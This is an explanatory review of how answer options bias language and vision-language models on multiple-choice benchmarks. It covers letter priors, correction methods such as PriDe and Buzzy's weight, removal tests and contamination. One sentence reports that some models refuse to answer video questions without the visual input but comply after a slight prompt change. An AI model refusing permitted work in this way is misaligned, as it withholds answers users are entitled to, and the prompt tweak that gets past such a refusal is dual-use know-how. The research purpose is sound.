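# Choice-induced answer bias in multiple-choice benchmarks, and why a fixed correction weight may not transfer across scientific domains

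## How answer options enter a model's decision

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, one of which is correct. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The format appeals to them largely because a program can easily mark the test by checking the letter the model picks against an answer key. Test writers call the wrong options distractors and usually try to make them plausible.

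A model can favour an option for reasons unrelated to the evidence that the question is meant to test, such as a preference for the letter A or for phrases that sound like a typical correct answer. Choice-induced bias is a preference of this kind that comes from showing the model the options. One remedy is to measure the model's preference with the evidence withheld, multiply it by a correction weight (α), and subtract the result from the model's ordinary scores. Roh, Park and colleagues (2026) do this for questions about images in *BUZZY*. They first presented the method in March 2026 as SciCon, and warned that a static weight might not suit every specialised dataset. By September they had renamed it Buzzy, kept the weight at 0.5 everywhere and dropped the warning. Whether the warning was justified depends a good deal on what the subtracted preference contains, and therefore on how the options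 reach the model.

### From test item to prompt

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes a score for every token that could come next. An evaluator inserts the question and the options into a template. Roh and colleagues' template starts with the question, followed by an instruction to choose exactly one option that best matches the image. It then lists each option on its own line, after its letter, and ends with a request for one letter only. The model therefore processes every distractor before it scores the answer letters.

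Evaluators can avoid this with a "cloze" format, in which the prompt holds only the question and the model scores each answer text as a continuation, without seeing the alternatives. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares this format with the lettered one. A hybrid format lists the options without letters and scores their full texts. Cloze scoring favors short answers, because an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and every extra token lowers it. It also favors common phrases, whatever the question. One correction subtracts the log-probability that the model gives the answer text on its own. This is closely related to the correction in Buzzy, with a weight of exactly one.

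Qian and colleagues found cloze scoring more informative than the lettered format for small models, though the lettered format became increasingly competitive as models grew. Most evidence on choice-induced bias concerns the lettered format.

### Logits and probabilities

Roh and colleagues give an example from MMSci, a benchmark built from figures in *Nature Communications*. Its figure compares two chemical marks on DNA, 5mC and 5hmC, in fertilised eggs from normal egg cells and from egg cells that lack the gene PGC7. The task is to choose the caption that best describes the whole figure. Option A concerns the expression of Tet genes during development. Option B, the correct one, reports more 5hmC in the maternal genome when PGC7 is missing. Option C places 5hmC mainly in the paternal genome of early mouse embryos, and option D reports 5hmC in rabbit and cattle eggs.

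The model's raw score for a letter is called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(c) = exp(ℓ(c)) / Σ exp(ℓ(c′))

Here ℓ(c) is the logit of option c, and the sum runs over all the options. When shown the figure, the model gave C a probability of 0.72 and B 0.24. If A and D shared the remaining 0.04 equally, logits of 5.00 for C, 3.90 for B and 1.42 for each of the others would produce these values. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 49.4, 4.1 and 4.1, which add up to roughly 206, and 148.4 divided by 206 is 0.72. Adding ten to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits, such as the 1.10 between C and B.

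When the researchers removed only the figure, the probability of C rose to 0.91 and that of B fell to 0.04, a gap of 3.12 logits. The figure had therefore shifted the comparison about two logits toward the correct answer, B, but the model still chose C when the figure was present. Caption C describes a real biological asymmetry, so it appeals to anyone who knows the field but has not looked closely at the figure. The researchers picked this item to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

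Reading the answer from the logits is convenient because a letter usually occupies a single token. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) confirms this for the letters A to J in all its main models, so it can take letter probabilities directly from the first step of the output. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, extract the logits for A, B, C and D at the last position of the prompt and apply softmax to them. Restricting the calculation to valid letters discards any probability the model assigned to spaces, punctuation or the opening words of a sentence.

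That restriction can misrepresent the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens. The model may be about to write "I believe the answer is…", in which case its first token is not an option letter, or it may produce "A" as the English article. Many evaluators therefore let the model write freely and extract the answer afterwards. *BenchMarker* (2026), for instance, prompts the model to think step by step and put its letter on the last line.

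A correction that works on logits is hard to apply to this second procedure. It also needs access that some providers withhold. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that letter probabilities were unavailable for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models it tested. Roh and colleagues require a single letter with no intermediate reasoning, so their results describe models that answer immediately.

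### Where a preference can come from

The first source of bias is an option's letter or position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, distinguish a preference for the symbol "A" from a preference for whichever option comes first. These usually coincide because A labels the first option. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the model llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original places. With the same questions and option texts, it scored 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A and 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

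A model's preferences also come from the content of the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, distinguish preferences based on individual options from those based on the options as a group. A model might avoid any option that contains "not", which it can do one option at a time. It might also pick the only even number among four options because it stands out, which requires comparing them. A model may even infer the question from the options. The preference for caption C in the MMSci example most likely comes from the caption's content, although the two published probabilities cannot rule out a preference for the letter C.

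A model may also recall the correct answer to a benchmark item that was in its training data, regardless of its general wording preferences. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests for this with 513 MMLU questions and six models. The test hides one wrong option, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it to write the missing text. The rationale is that knowing the subject does not reveal how a test writer phrased a wrong answer. A reply counts as a partial match if at least half the tokens overlap.

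This test is sensible for most items but fails for some. For example, Zheng and colleagues reproduce an MMLU question that asks which input is forbidden in an electronic circuit. Its options are the four combinations of two binary values, so anyone who sees three of them can write the fourth.

### What each removal test isolates

Researchers test how much a model's choice depends on these preferences by removing part of the item and asking the model again. Papers often describe the results in similar terms ("shortcuts", "priors", "bias"), but the tests leave different parts of the item in the prompt.

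| Test | What the prompt still holds | What can still drive the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | Letters and option texts | Letter or position, wording, memory |
| Text only (figure removed) | Question, letters and option texts | All of these, plus whatever the question itself supports |
| Empty options, question kept | Question and bare letters | Letter or position, memory of the correct letter |
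| Empty options, neutral question | Bare letters or identical placeholders | Letter or position |

The options-only test gives a model the answer options without the question. Balepur and colleagues delete the question and argue that a model should then do no better than a rule that always picks the most frequent correct letter. Song and Park instead replace every token of the question with a mask, which preserves the shape of the prompt. With the question masked, their three models averaged between 26.7% and 58.0% on four benchmarks, where guessing would give 25%. Any success above guessing must come from the options, though the models may use them to make fairly sophisticated inferences about the missing question.

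When an item includes an image, "without the question" is ambiguous because the image could be either kept or removed. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) checked their Polish benchmark by removing the question but keeping the image and options, then reviewing items that models still solved more than about 60% of the time. This is a useful check on whether the question matters, but a model can still answer correctly by looking at the image. Removing the question from a caption-matching item like the MMSci one would take away almost no information, because the question only asks for the best caption.

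The text-only test removes the figure and keeps the question. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models the text of 18 vision-language benchmarks without the images. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge across disciplines. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports 58% to 63% for Gemini-3.1-Pro on three video benchmarks without the video. It also finds that some models refuse to answer without the visual input but comply after a slight change to the prompt. Low text-only accuracy may therefore partly reflect refusals. Reading the letter logits avoids this problem, because the model assigns them even when it would refuse to answer.

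*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) points out that if only the image changes, the difference in accuracy measures what the image contributed. The remaining accuracy does not necessarily measure choice-induced bias, because the model still sees the question when the image is removed. Yuan and colleagues trace success without the image to wording that gives the answer away and to ordinary knowledge of the world. Suppose an item shows a diagram of a plant cell and asks which structure carries out photosynthesis. A model that answers "chloroplast" without the diagram has used the question properly. The item is a poor test of vision, but the model's preference is not a bias created by the options.

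The text-only score therefore reflects the question as well as the model's preference among the options, and the question's influence varies by benchmark. In the MMSci item, the question carries no biological information, so the text-only score is nearly an options-only score, and subtracting a fraction of it removes mostly unwanted preference. In an exam-style item, most of the relevant facts may be in the question, so subtracting the same fraction may remove a good deal of legitimate knowledge.

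In one test, Balepur and colleagues gave four models each question with the four option letters but no text after them. Above-chance accuracy would suggest that a model remembers which letter was correct, but they found no strong evidence of this. The test would miss memorization in a model that had trained on the same questions with the options in a different order.

Roh and colleagues describe a stricter version, which an earlier correction method uses to estimate letter preferences. It replaces the question with a neutral instruction and the text of every option with the word "Option", so the options differ only in letter and position.

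Subtracting one test's result from another's, for example options-only from text-only, gives a reasonable approximation of the question's contribution. It is only an approximation because the altered prompts are unusual inputs, and a model may handle them oddly. Balepur and colleagues sometimes got answers such as "E" to a four-option item, and scored these as random guesses.

### Accuracy, chance and macro-F1

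Accuracy is the share of items on which the correct option scores highest. If the correct option ties with others for the highest score, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) gives it an equal share of the credit.

Chance level is the average accuracy expected from blind guessing. It is 25% if every item has four options. If the number of options varies, it is the average of 1/n across items, where n is the number of options for an item. For example, if half the items have two options and half have eight, chance level is 31.25%. Dividing one by the average number of options, five, would incorrectly give 20%.

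The chance level matters when comparing a removal test with the full test. Song and Park report 60.2% on MMLU with the question and 32.5% with the question masked. Qian and colleagues describe a common rescaling that subtracts the chance level and divides by the distance from chance to a perfect score. On that scale the two figures become 0.47 and 0.10, so about a fifth of the performance remains when the question is masked, compared with more than half on the raw scale.

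Accuracy can hide a model's overuse of some answer letters, so some papers also report macro-F1. For each letter, precision is how often the letter was correct when the model chose it, and recall is how often the model chose the letter when it was correct. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the letters, so a rare letter counts as much as a common one. A model that always answers A on a balanced four-option test has an accuracy of 25%. Its F1 is 0.4 for A and zero for the other three letters, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.10.

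Accuracy and macro-F1 can also diverge on real benchmarks. Roh and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B without any correction. It scored 76.5% accuracy and 76.4 macro-F1 on the general benchmark MMBench, but 46.5% accuracy and 29.1 macro-F1 on MMSci. A gap as large as the one on MMSci arises when a model does much worse on some answer letters than on others, and rare letters can widen it.

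## Preferences for letters and positions

A preference for an answer letter is the easiest preference to isolate because it doesn't depend on the question or the content of the options. Zheng and colleagues sampled 1,000 MMLU questions in which each of the four letters was correct 250 times. Llama-30B chose A for 34.6% of them, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo favored C, choosing it for 32.3%.

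To find out whether such a model favours the symbol "A" or the first place in the list, the researchers shuffled the letters in one version of the prompt, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and removed them in another. Shuffling separates symbol from position, and removing the letters leaves only position. They then measured each model's accuracy on the questions where A was correct, where B was correct and so on, and took the standard deviation of those four scores. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the ordinary prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of that model's preference was for the symbols.

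Removing the letters had less consistent effects on other models. It lowered llama-30B's spread only from 8.5 to 7.0 and raised llama-2-13B's from 7.5 to 9.6. The comparison is imperfect for these open models, because without letters the researchers had to score the full text of each option, which introduces the biases of cloze scoring. Position does seem to matter, but irregularly. Simple instructions didn't help much either. GPT-3.5-turbo's spread was still 6.1 when the researchers told it that the options were in random order, and 4.5 when they asked it to reason first.

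### Estimating and removing the letter prior

The letter prior is a model's preference for a letter or position, regardless of the answer text that appears there. Zheng and colleagues' correction method, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), estimates the combined effect of letter and position and divides it out, without separating the two.

PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, the prior for that letter and the model's belief in the option it currently labels. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

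log P(i) = b(i) + c(option shown at i) − log Z

Here b(i) is the log prior for letter i, c is the log of the model's belief in an option, and Z rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. The method also assumes that reordering the options changes neither b nor c.

Now rotate the options, so that A B C D becomes D A B C and so on, until every option has appeared once at every letter. For any one letter, the average of log P(i) over the rotations contains b(i), the average of c over all the options, and the average of log Z. The last two are the same for every letter. Applying softmax to the averages removes them and leaves the prior:

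prior(i) = softmax( average over rotations of log P(i) )

To correct an answer, PriDe divides each letter's probability by its prior and rescales.

Suppose a model answering a two-option question gives A 0.857 and B 0.143, then gives A 0.40 and B 0.60 after the options swap places. Averaging the logarithms for each letter is equivalent to taking geometric means, which are √(0.857 × 0.40) = 0.586 for A and √(0.143 × 0.60) = 0.293 for B. These rescale to a prior of 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B, a two-to-one preference for A. If the model gives A 0.55 and B 0.45 on a new question, dividing by the prior gives 0.825 and 1.35, which rescale to 0.38 and 0.62, so the answer changes from A to B.

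Rotating every item in a four-option test would take four times as much computation. PriDe rotates a small sample, typically 5% of the items, averages their priors, and applies that average to the rest, which adds only 15% to the computation. It needs no answer key. Across 20 models, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points on MMLU and 1.3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Rotating every item and averaging the results raised accuracy more, by 4.9 and 5.7 points respectively.

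PriDe helped most where the bias was large. It cut Llama-2-7B's spread on MMLU from 23.0 to 5.5. Llama-2-70B had the smallest initial spread of all the models, 4.1, and PriDe raised it to 5.7, which suggests that an average prior can overcorrect a model with little bias.

A correction that improves overall accuracy can still turn some right answers into wrong ones. On MMLU, PriDe changed 11.8% of llama-30B's answers. Of those changes, 31.4% went from wrong to right, 25.2% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another. Accuracy therefore rose by less than one percentage point. Most changes were on items where the model had low confidence, which is one reason to make a correction depend on confidence, as some later methods do.

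### Does the prior carry over to another domain?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a prior estimated in one domain could correct answers in another. The five domains were the four subject groups of MMLU (STEM, social science, humanities and other) and ARC-Challenge. In each, they estimated the prior from 5% of the items and used it to correct answers in the other domains. Averaged over the 20 models, the transferred priors still reduced the bias reasonably well. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the domains were far apart, for instance when a prior from STEM or the humanities was used to correct ARC. The researchers therefore advise re-estimating the prior whenever a shift in domain is predictable.

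This is the best evidence that some corrections for choice-induced bias do transfer, plausibly because the letters A to D recur in every dataset and a model tends to treat them similarly wherever they appear. Llama-30B preferred A and B on every benchmark, and GPT-3.5-turbo preferred C and B. With five worked examples in the prompt, llama-30B favoured C, which it had avoided without them, so the prompt format may matter more than the subject. Priors transferred slightly less well in that setting, where the examples changed from task to task.

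The test covered only text questions with four options, and averaging over 20 models can hide failures in individual ones. It also doesn't show whether Buzzy's correction weight transfers between datasets. PriDe carries an estimated preference from one domain to another and always removes all of it, whereas Buzzy measures the preference separately for each item and carries over only the weight.

Later researchers have mostly not relied on transferring a prior between datasets. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which uses PriDe as a baseline, estimates a new prior for each dataset. This takes little computation and follows the original advice.

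Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested whether corrections of this kind also work for vision-language models. Position matters in these models too. Reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets, and 30% to 45% on MMMU. Zhang averaged each option's log-probabilities over all rotations. This uses the same sum as PriDe but follows the option instead of the letter, so the letter preference cancels. For four Qwen models, this raised accuracy in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

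Both losses came on EuroSAT, where the model must name the land use in a satellite image. Every EuroSAT item has the same ten options in the same order, so "annual crop" is always first and "pasture" always sixth. A preference for the first position is therefore also a preference for annual crops, and averaging removes both. For one model, accuracy on pasture rose from 30% to 51% while accuracy on annual crops fell from 55% to 36%. Its overall accuracy dropped by 2.8 points, but the loss was no longer statistically clear once Zhang allowed for the small number of classes.

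Zhang also tried estimating a prior for the answers themselves on A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions about photographs. The average probability a model gave an answer correlated strongly (0.83 to 0.86) with how often that answer was correct. Dividing by this prior removed useful knowledge, and each model answered between 2 and 15 fewer questions correctly out of 1,145. A letter prior is safer to remove because, on a well-shuffled test, an option's letter is unrelated to whether the option is correct, while its wording may be related.

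### One bias score, two behaviours

PriDe's evaluation relies on a score that pools all the answers on a benchmark. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that such scores combine two separate behaviours. The tests covered 41 open-weight model checkpoints, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks.

One of their examples is a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when A was "heat". The researchers call this a flip because the chosen option changed even though the letter did not. The flip rate is the share of items whose chosen option changes in at least one rotation.

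The other behaviour is the tendency of flipping answers to favour certain letters. Positional skew measures this as the standard deviation of the letters' shares of answers among the items that flip. It is zero if every letter has an equal share, and large if most of the answers are the same letter.

The two are linked by a short calculation. Suppose each item has K options and the evaluator asks it once per rotation. An item that never flips follows the same option through every position, so its answers land once on each letter and contribute an even share of 1/K. Only flipping items can make the overall letter shares uneven. Write F for the flip rate, g(r) for the share of flipping items' answers at letter r, and f(r) for the share of all answers there. Then

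f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

Taking the standard deviation over the letters gives

SD(f) = F × SD(g)

Uneven letter use therefore equals the flip rate times the positional skew. This is exact, and it needs no answer key.

A score based on letter use can be the same for two models even if one changes its answer twice as often when the options are reordered. In a hypothetical example, model X changes its answer on 40% of items, and its answers on those items are split 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% across A to D. Model Y changes its answer on only 20% of items, but its answers on them are split 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. If each model's remaining answers are spread evenly across the four letters, both choose A 31% of the time overall, B 25%, C 23% and D 21%.

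The identity holds only for balanced orderings, in which each option appears equally often at each letter. With four random orderings per item, uneven letter use typically differed from the product by about a sixth. An ordinary benchmark run uses a single ordering, so it cannot reveal flips.

Across the 41 checkpoints, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, so uncertainty roughly determines how often answers change. The skew had a much weaker correlation with accuracy (−0.33). It followed the letter prior instead, and the answers that flipped tended to move toward the letters that, by PriDe's estimate, the model favoured.

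### What each correction changes

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method they call the reversal product. The model answers each question twice, with the options in a given order and then in reverse. The method multiplies the two probabilities that each option receives and picks the option with the largest product. The results below come from benchmarks with at least three options. The accuracy range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when all correct answers are placed at each letter in turn.

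| Correction | Accuracy range (points) | Items that stop / start flipping (%) | Model pairs that swap rank (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in items always answered with the same wrong option (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | 15.4 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5 / 2.7 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 15.9 / 0.9 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 16.7 / 1.0 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

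PriDe cut the accuracy range from 16.7 to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because nearly as many items started flipping as stopped. Among the flipping items, the share of answers on the letter that PriDe's prior favoured most fell from 34.9% to 22.8%.

The radiator question suggests how this can happen. In the three rotations the model got wrong, A beat the correct letter by 0.56 to 0.44 twice and by 0.68 to 0.32 once. Suppose the estimated prior favours A over each other letter by 1.5 to 1. Dividing it out would reverse the two close results but not the third. The model would choose A less often, but the item would still flip. If PriDe's assumptions held exactly and it used the right prior for each item, the flips would disappear apart from ties. Instead, it applies one average prior to all items. Ok and colleagues did not establish how much of the remaining flipping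 comes from that averaging and how much from estimation error or a failure of the assumptions.

The reversal product resolved many more flips than PriDe, but about 39% of the flips it resolved settled on a wrong option. PriDe's proportion was almost the same, at 38%, so the reversal product added more stable errors mainly because it resolved more flips. In nine out of ten of these cases, the wrong option was already the one the model chose most often across the orderings, so the method mostly made existing errors consistent.

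Reversing the options also removes only part of a letter preference. With four options, A swaps with D and B with C, so each option receives the combined preference for a letter and its mirror image. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels completely, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains in full, and a preference for A alone remains in part. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the models' logits on MMLU. On average, about half of a model's own letter preference remained after the reversal.

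A standard bias score would have missed most of these differences. On balanced orderings, PriDe and the reversal product both lowered Zheng and colleagues' spread of accuracy across letters from 0.064 to 0.036, so the methods look equivalent on that measure. Judged by the flip rate alone, PriDe would seem to have no effect. The difference between the methods matters for leaderboards because PriDe left the share of model pairs that swap rank at 15.4%, while the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%.

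Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, report a similar conflict between scores. They tested three models of about three billion parameters on four datasets. On average, PriDe reduced the spread of accuracy across letters by 24% but increased the measured variation in each option's probability between orderings by about 180%. However, the spread fell in only three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, all with Llama 3.2, while the variation between orderings rose in eleven. The evidence that the two measures disagree is convincing, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

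Letter preferences may also be a smaller problem for some newer models. Ok and colleagues gave three closed models, gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-6-luna, 535 MMLU questions and found that reordering the options flipped answers at rates of 3.6%, 11.6% and 34.2%, respectively. Much of this was ordinary randomness. For the first two models, repeating a question with the options in the same order changed the answer about as often as reordering them did. A conservative test found no significant letter skew in any of the three.

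### How much of the prior to remove

PriDe divides by the whole prior, but one can also raise the prior to a power α first. In logarithms the corrected score is

log P(i) − α × log prior(i)

The power α is therefore a correction weight like Buzzy's, applied to a letter prior instead of a text-only score. Setting α = 0 makes no correction, and α = 1 gives PriDe. In the two-option example above, the answer switches from A to B when α is above about 0.29. Weights already vary in practice. According to Zhang, the tool AnyJev defaults to 0.75 when it estimates the prior from the test items, and to 1 when it uses prompts without content.

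Ok and colleagues tried weights of 0.5 and 1. As a control, they also divided by a prior with the estimated values assigned to the wrong letters.

| Prior and weight | Change in positional skew | Change in flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated, 0.5 | −27% | −2% | +0.40 |
| Estimated, 1 | −36% | −2% | +0.47 |
| Wrong letters, 0.5 | +14% | +3% | −0.17 |
| Wrong letters, 1 | +34% | +7% | −0.58 |

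The percentages here are converted from the researchers' average log changes. Halving the weight kept about 85% of the accuracy gain when the prior was right, but only about 30% of the loss when it was wrong. A weight near 0.5 is therefore a sensible hedge when the quality of the estimate is unknown. This gives some support to Buzzy's choice, since a text-only score includes any letter preference the model has. But these are averages over many models and benchmarks at just two weights, so we can't tell from them whether the best weight is the same for each dataset. Neither weight reduced flips much, and a larger one probably wouldn't either, since doubling the weight made almost no difference.

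## Preferences that come from what the options say

A letter prior stays roughly constant across a benchmark, but a preference for particular answer texts changes with every item. Researchers usually study text preferences with the options-only test. If each letter is correct equally often, always favouring one letter scores no better than chance, so a higher score must come from the texts.

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues ran this test with four open models and three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher from the options alone than a rule that always picks the most frequent correct letter. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2-70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above the rule. HellaSwag was the only one of the three in which people wrote the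 correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed many of the correct answers.

To find out whether models judge each option by itself, the researchers showed them one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. A model that marked two options true, one of them correct, scored one half for that item, as if it had guessed between them. It scored zero if it marked only wrong options true, and a quarter if it marked none. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that comparing options helps. However, judging a single option is also a more unusual task than choosing among four, and Falcon-40B did so badly at it that the researchers left it out. On HellaSwag, two of the three remaining models did better with one option at a time.

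To test whether models infer the missing question, the researchers asked each one to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as with the options alone, and substituting a random question from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers also read the questions LLaMA-2 had written for 50 ARC items it answered correctly. The options could answer 43 of these questions, and 18 of the 43 had the same meaning as the original. Question inference seems to account for some of the success, but probably not all. Two years later, *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) still describes the mechanism as unclear.

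### Did the models memorize the items?

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, attribute most options-only success to contamination, meaning that the model's training data contained the benchmark's items. They tested 17 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on six benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and the Chinese exam collections CMMLU and C-Eval. They left out chat models, which may have learned to refuse a prompt without a question. The vast majority of models scored well above chance without the question. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question and 89.2% with it.

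The researchers then changed the options or the model's training to look for the cause.

| Change | Model | Benchmark | Options-only accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | Average of 17 | ARC-Challenge | 38.4 | 38.2 |
| Replace the wrong options | Qwen2-72B | MMLU | 48.8 | 35.3 |
| Replace the wrong options | Qwen2-72B | C-Eval | 53.2 | 32.5 |
| Replace the wrong options | Qwen2-72B | CMMLU | 43.9 | 30.7 |
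| Train on the tested subjects | LLaMA-2-7B | MMLU | 30.8 | 63.1 |
| Train on other subjects only | LLaMA-2-7B | MMLU | 27.7 | 36.5 |
| Train on the tested subjects | LLaMA-3-8B | CMMLU | 33.3 | 62.9 |
| Train on other subjects only | LLaMA-3-8B | CMMLU | 32.0 | 34.4 |

Shuffling the options made almost no difference. The significance test treats the 17 accuracies before and after shuffling as if they came from unrelated models, so it could miss a small effect, but the averages on ARC are nearly identical. The success therefore doesn't come from a lucky match between a model's letter preferences and the answer key, or from remembering that the answer to a certain item was C.

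Next, the researchers kept each correct answer but replaced the three wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. If the appeal of the correct answers alone explained the models' choices, accuracy should have held steady. It fell sharply, and Cao and colleagues conclude that an answer's appeal, which they call its popularity, has a relatively minor effect. That seems to understate the effect, because Qwen2-72B kept about 43% of its advantage over chance on MMLU, scoring 23.8 points above chance before the change and 10.3 points above it afterwards. The equivalent figures are 27% on C-Eval and 30% on CMMLU.

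The rest of the advantage depended on the original wrong options, so the researchers suspected that models had memorized whole sets of options. But the original options may also have shown what the question was about or made the correct answer stand out, and replacing them would remove those clues even for a model with no memory of the items.

To test memorization directly, the researchers trained models on benchmark items. Options-only accuracy rose with the number of items used, with correlations above 0.92 on MMLU, CMMLU and HellaSwag. To check that the models were not just learning a benchmark's style, the researchers trained a model on 15 of 30 subjects and tested it on both halves. On MMLU, accuracy rose by 32.3 points on the subjects in the training set and by 8.8 points on the others.

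Most of the increase therefore came from memory of particular items. But the model also gained 8.8 points on items it had not trained on, more than a quarter of the 32.3-point increase. It may have learned what correct MMLU answers tend to look like, or picked up facts from closely related subjects. On CMMLU, the gain on untrained items was only 2.4 points, so how much a model can learn this way probably varies between benchmarks.

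The larger problem is that the researchers introduced this contamination themselves. Their experiment shows that training on test items can produce high options-only accuracy, but not that this happened in the 17 public models, whose training data is largely unknown. In the experiments that varied the number of items, the models also trained on each item four times, which is much more exposure than a stray copy on a web page would give. A better test would give the public models new items written in the same style after the models' training ended. If contamination is the main cause, options-only accuracy should fall most of the way to chance.

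The public models' results provide some circumstantial evidence of contamination. Without the question, LLaMA-3 behaved very differently on English benchmarks than on Chinese ones, which could reflect contamination or just its skill in each language. MiniCPM3-4B's results are harder to explain by skill, because it did much worse than LLaMA-3-70B on CMMLU with the question but better without it. Contamination could plausibly explain this, as could heavy training on similar Chinese exam material.

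Cao and colleagues are considering contamination in which a model recognizes a set of option texts and remembers which one was correct. This would not contradict the results of the earlier memorization test by Balepur and colleagues, which could detect only memory of the correct letter.

Cao and colleagues also built a contamination detector, OPD, based on the options-only test. It shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item if the model picks the correct option at least twice. They tested it on 5,000 HellaSwag items that a model had trained on and 5,000 MMLU items that served as the clean set. It flagged 85% of the contaminated items, and 76% of the items it flagged were contaminated. These figures imply that it also flagged about 26% of the clean items, the same rate expected from blind guessing. Because the two groups came from different benchmarks, the detector may also have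 partly separated HellaSwag from MMLU. HellaSwag items left out of the training would have been a fairer comparison.

### Popular wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) seem to take a different view of popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* measures an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. In one example, the correct answer is Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chooses the more popular Marguerite of Valois.

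Their benchmark, PopMCQ, contains 12,210 questions, most of which have names as answers. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers selected different sets of three of these while keeping the question and correct answer the same. They tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

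| Wrong options | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| The three most popular, all more popular than the answer | 45.5 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| Less popular than the answer, where possible | 44.9 | 41.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

Making the wrong options more popular hardly changed these models' accuracy, and Gemma's even improved. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names may be easier to rule out if they have little to do with the question. They say their claim is about which wrong options the models choose, not how often the models are wrong.

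Every wrong option in the popular set is more popular than the correct answer. When models got questions in this set wrong after answering them correctly without options, 99.8% of the errors went to an option more popular than the correct answer, but a model that guessed blindly would produce the same result. The strong negative correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option (−0.86 on average) is largely built in for the same reason.

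A more useful measure is how errors divide among the three wrong options. If a model had no preference, two thirds of its errors would go to the two most popular wrong options. The published figures for five models on MuSiQue imply that 94% to 96% did, though ties in the popularity scores might inflate this. The preference also looks weaker in another design, where the correct answer is "None of the above" and the other options are one very popular name and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the correct option 11%, which leaves an average of about 27% for each obscure name. Popularity probably attracts errors, but how strongly is uncertain.

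The third row of the table is a weak control because the researchers used the random set whenever a question had too few unpopular wrong answers. They must have done this often. The options that models chose in this design were, on average, slightly more popular than the correct answers, which would be impossible if the correct answer were always the most popular option.

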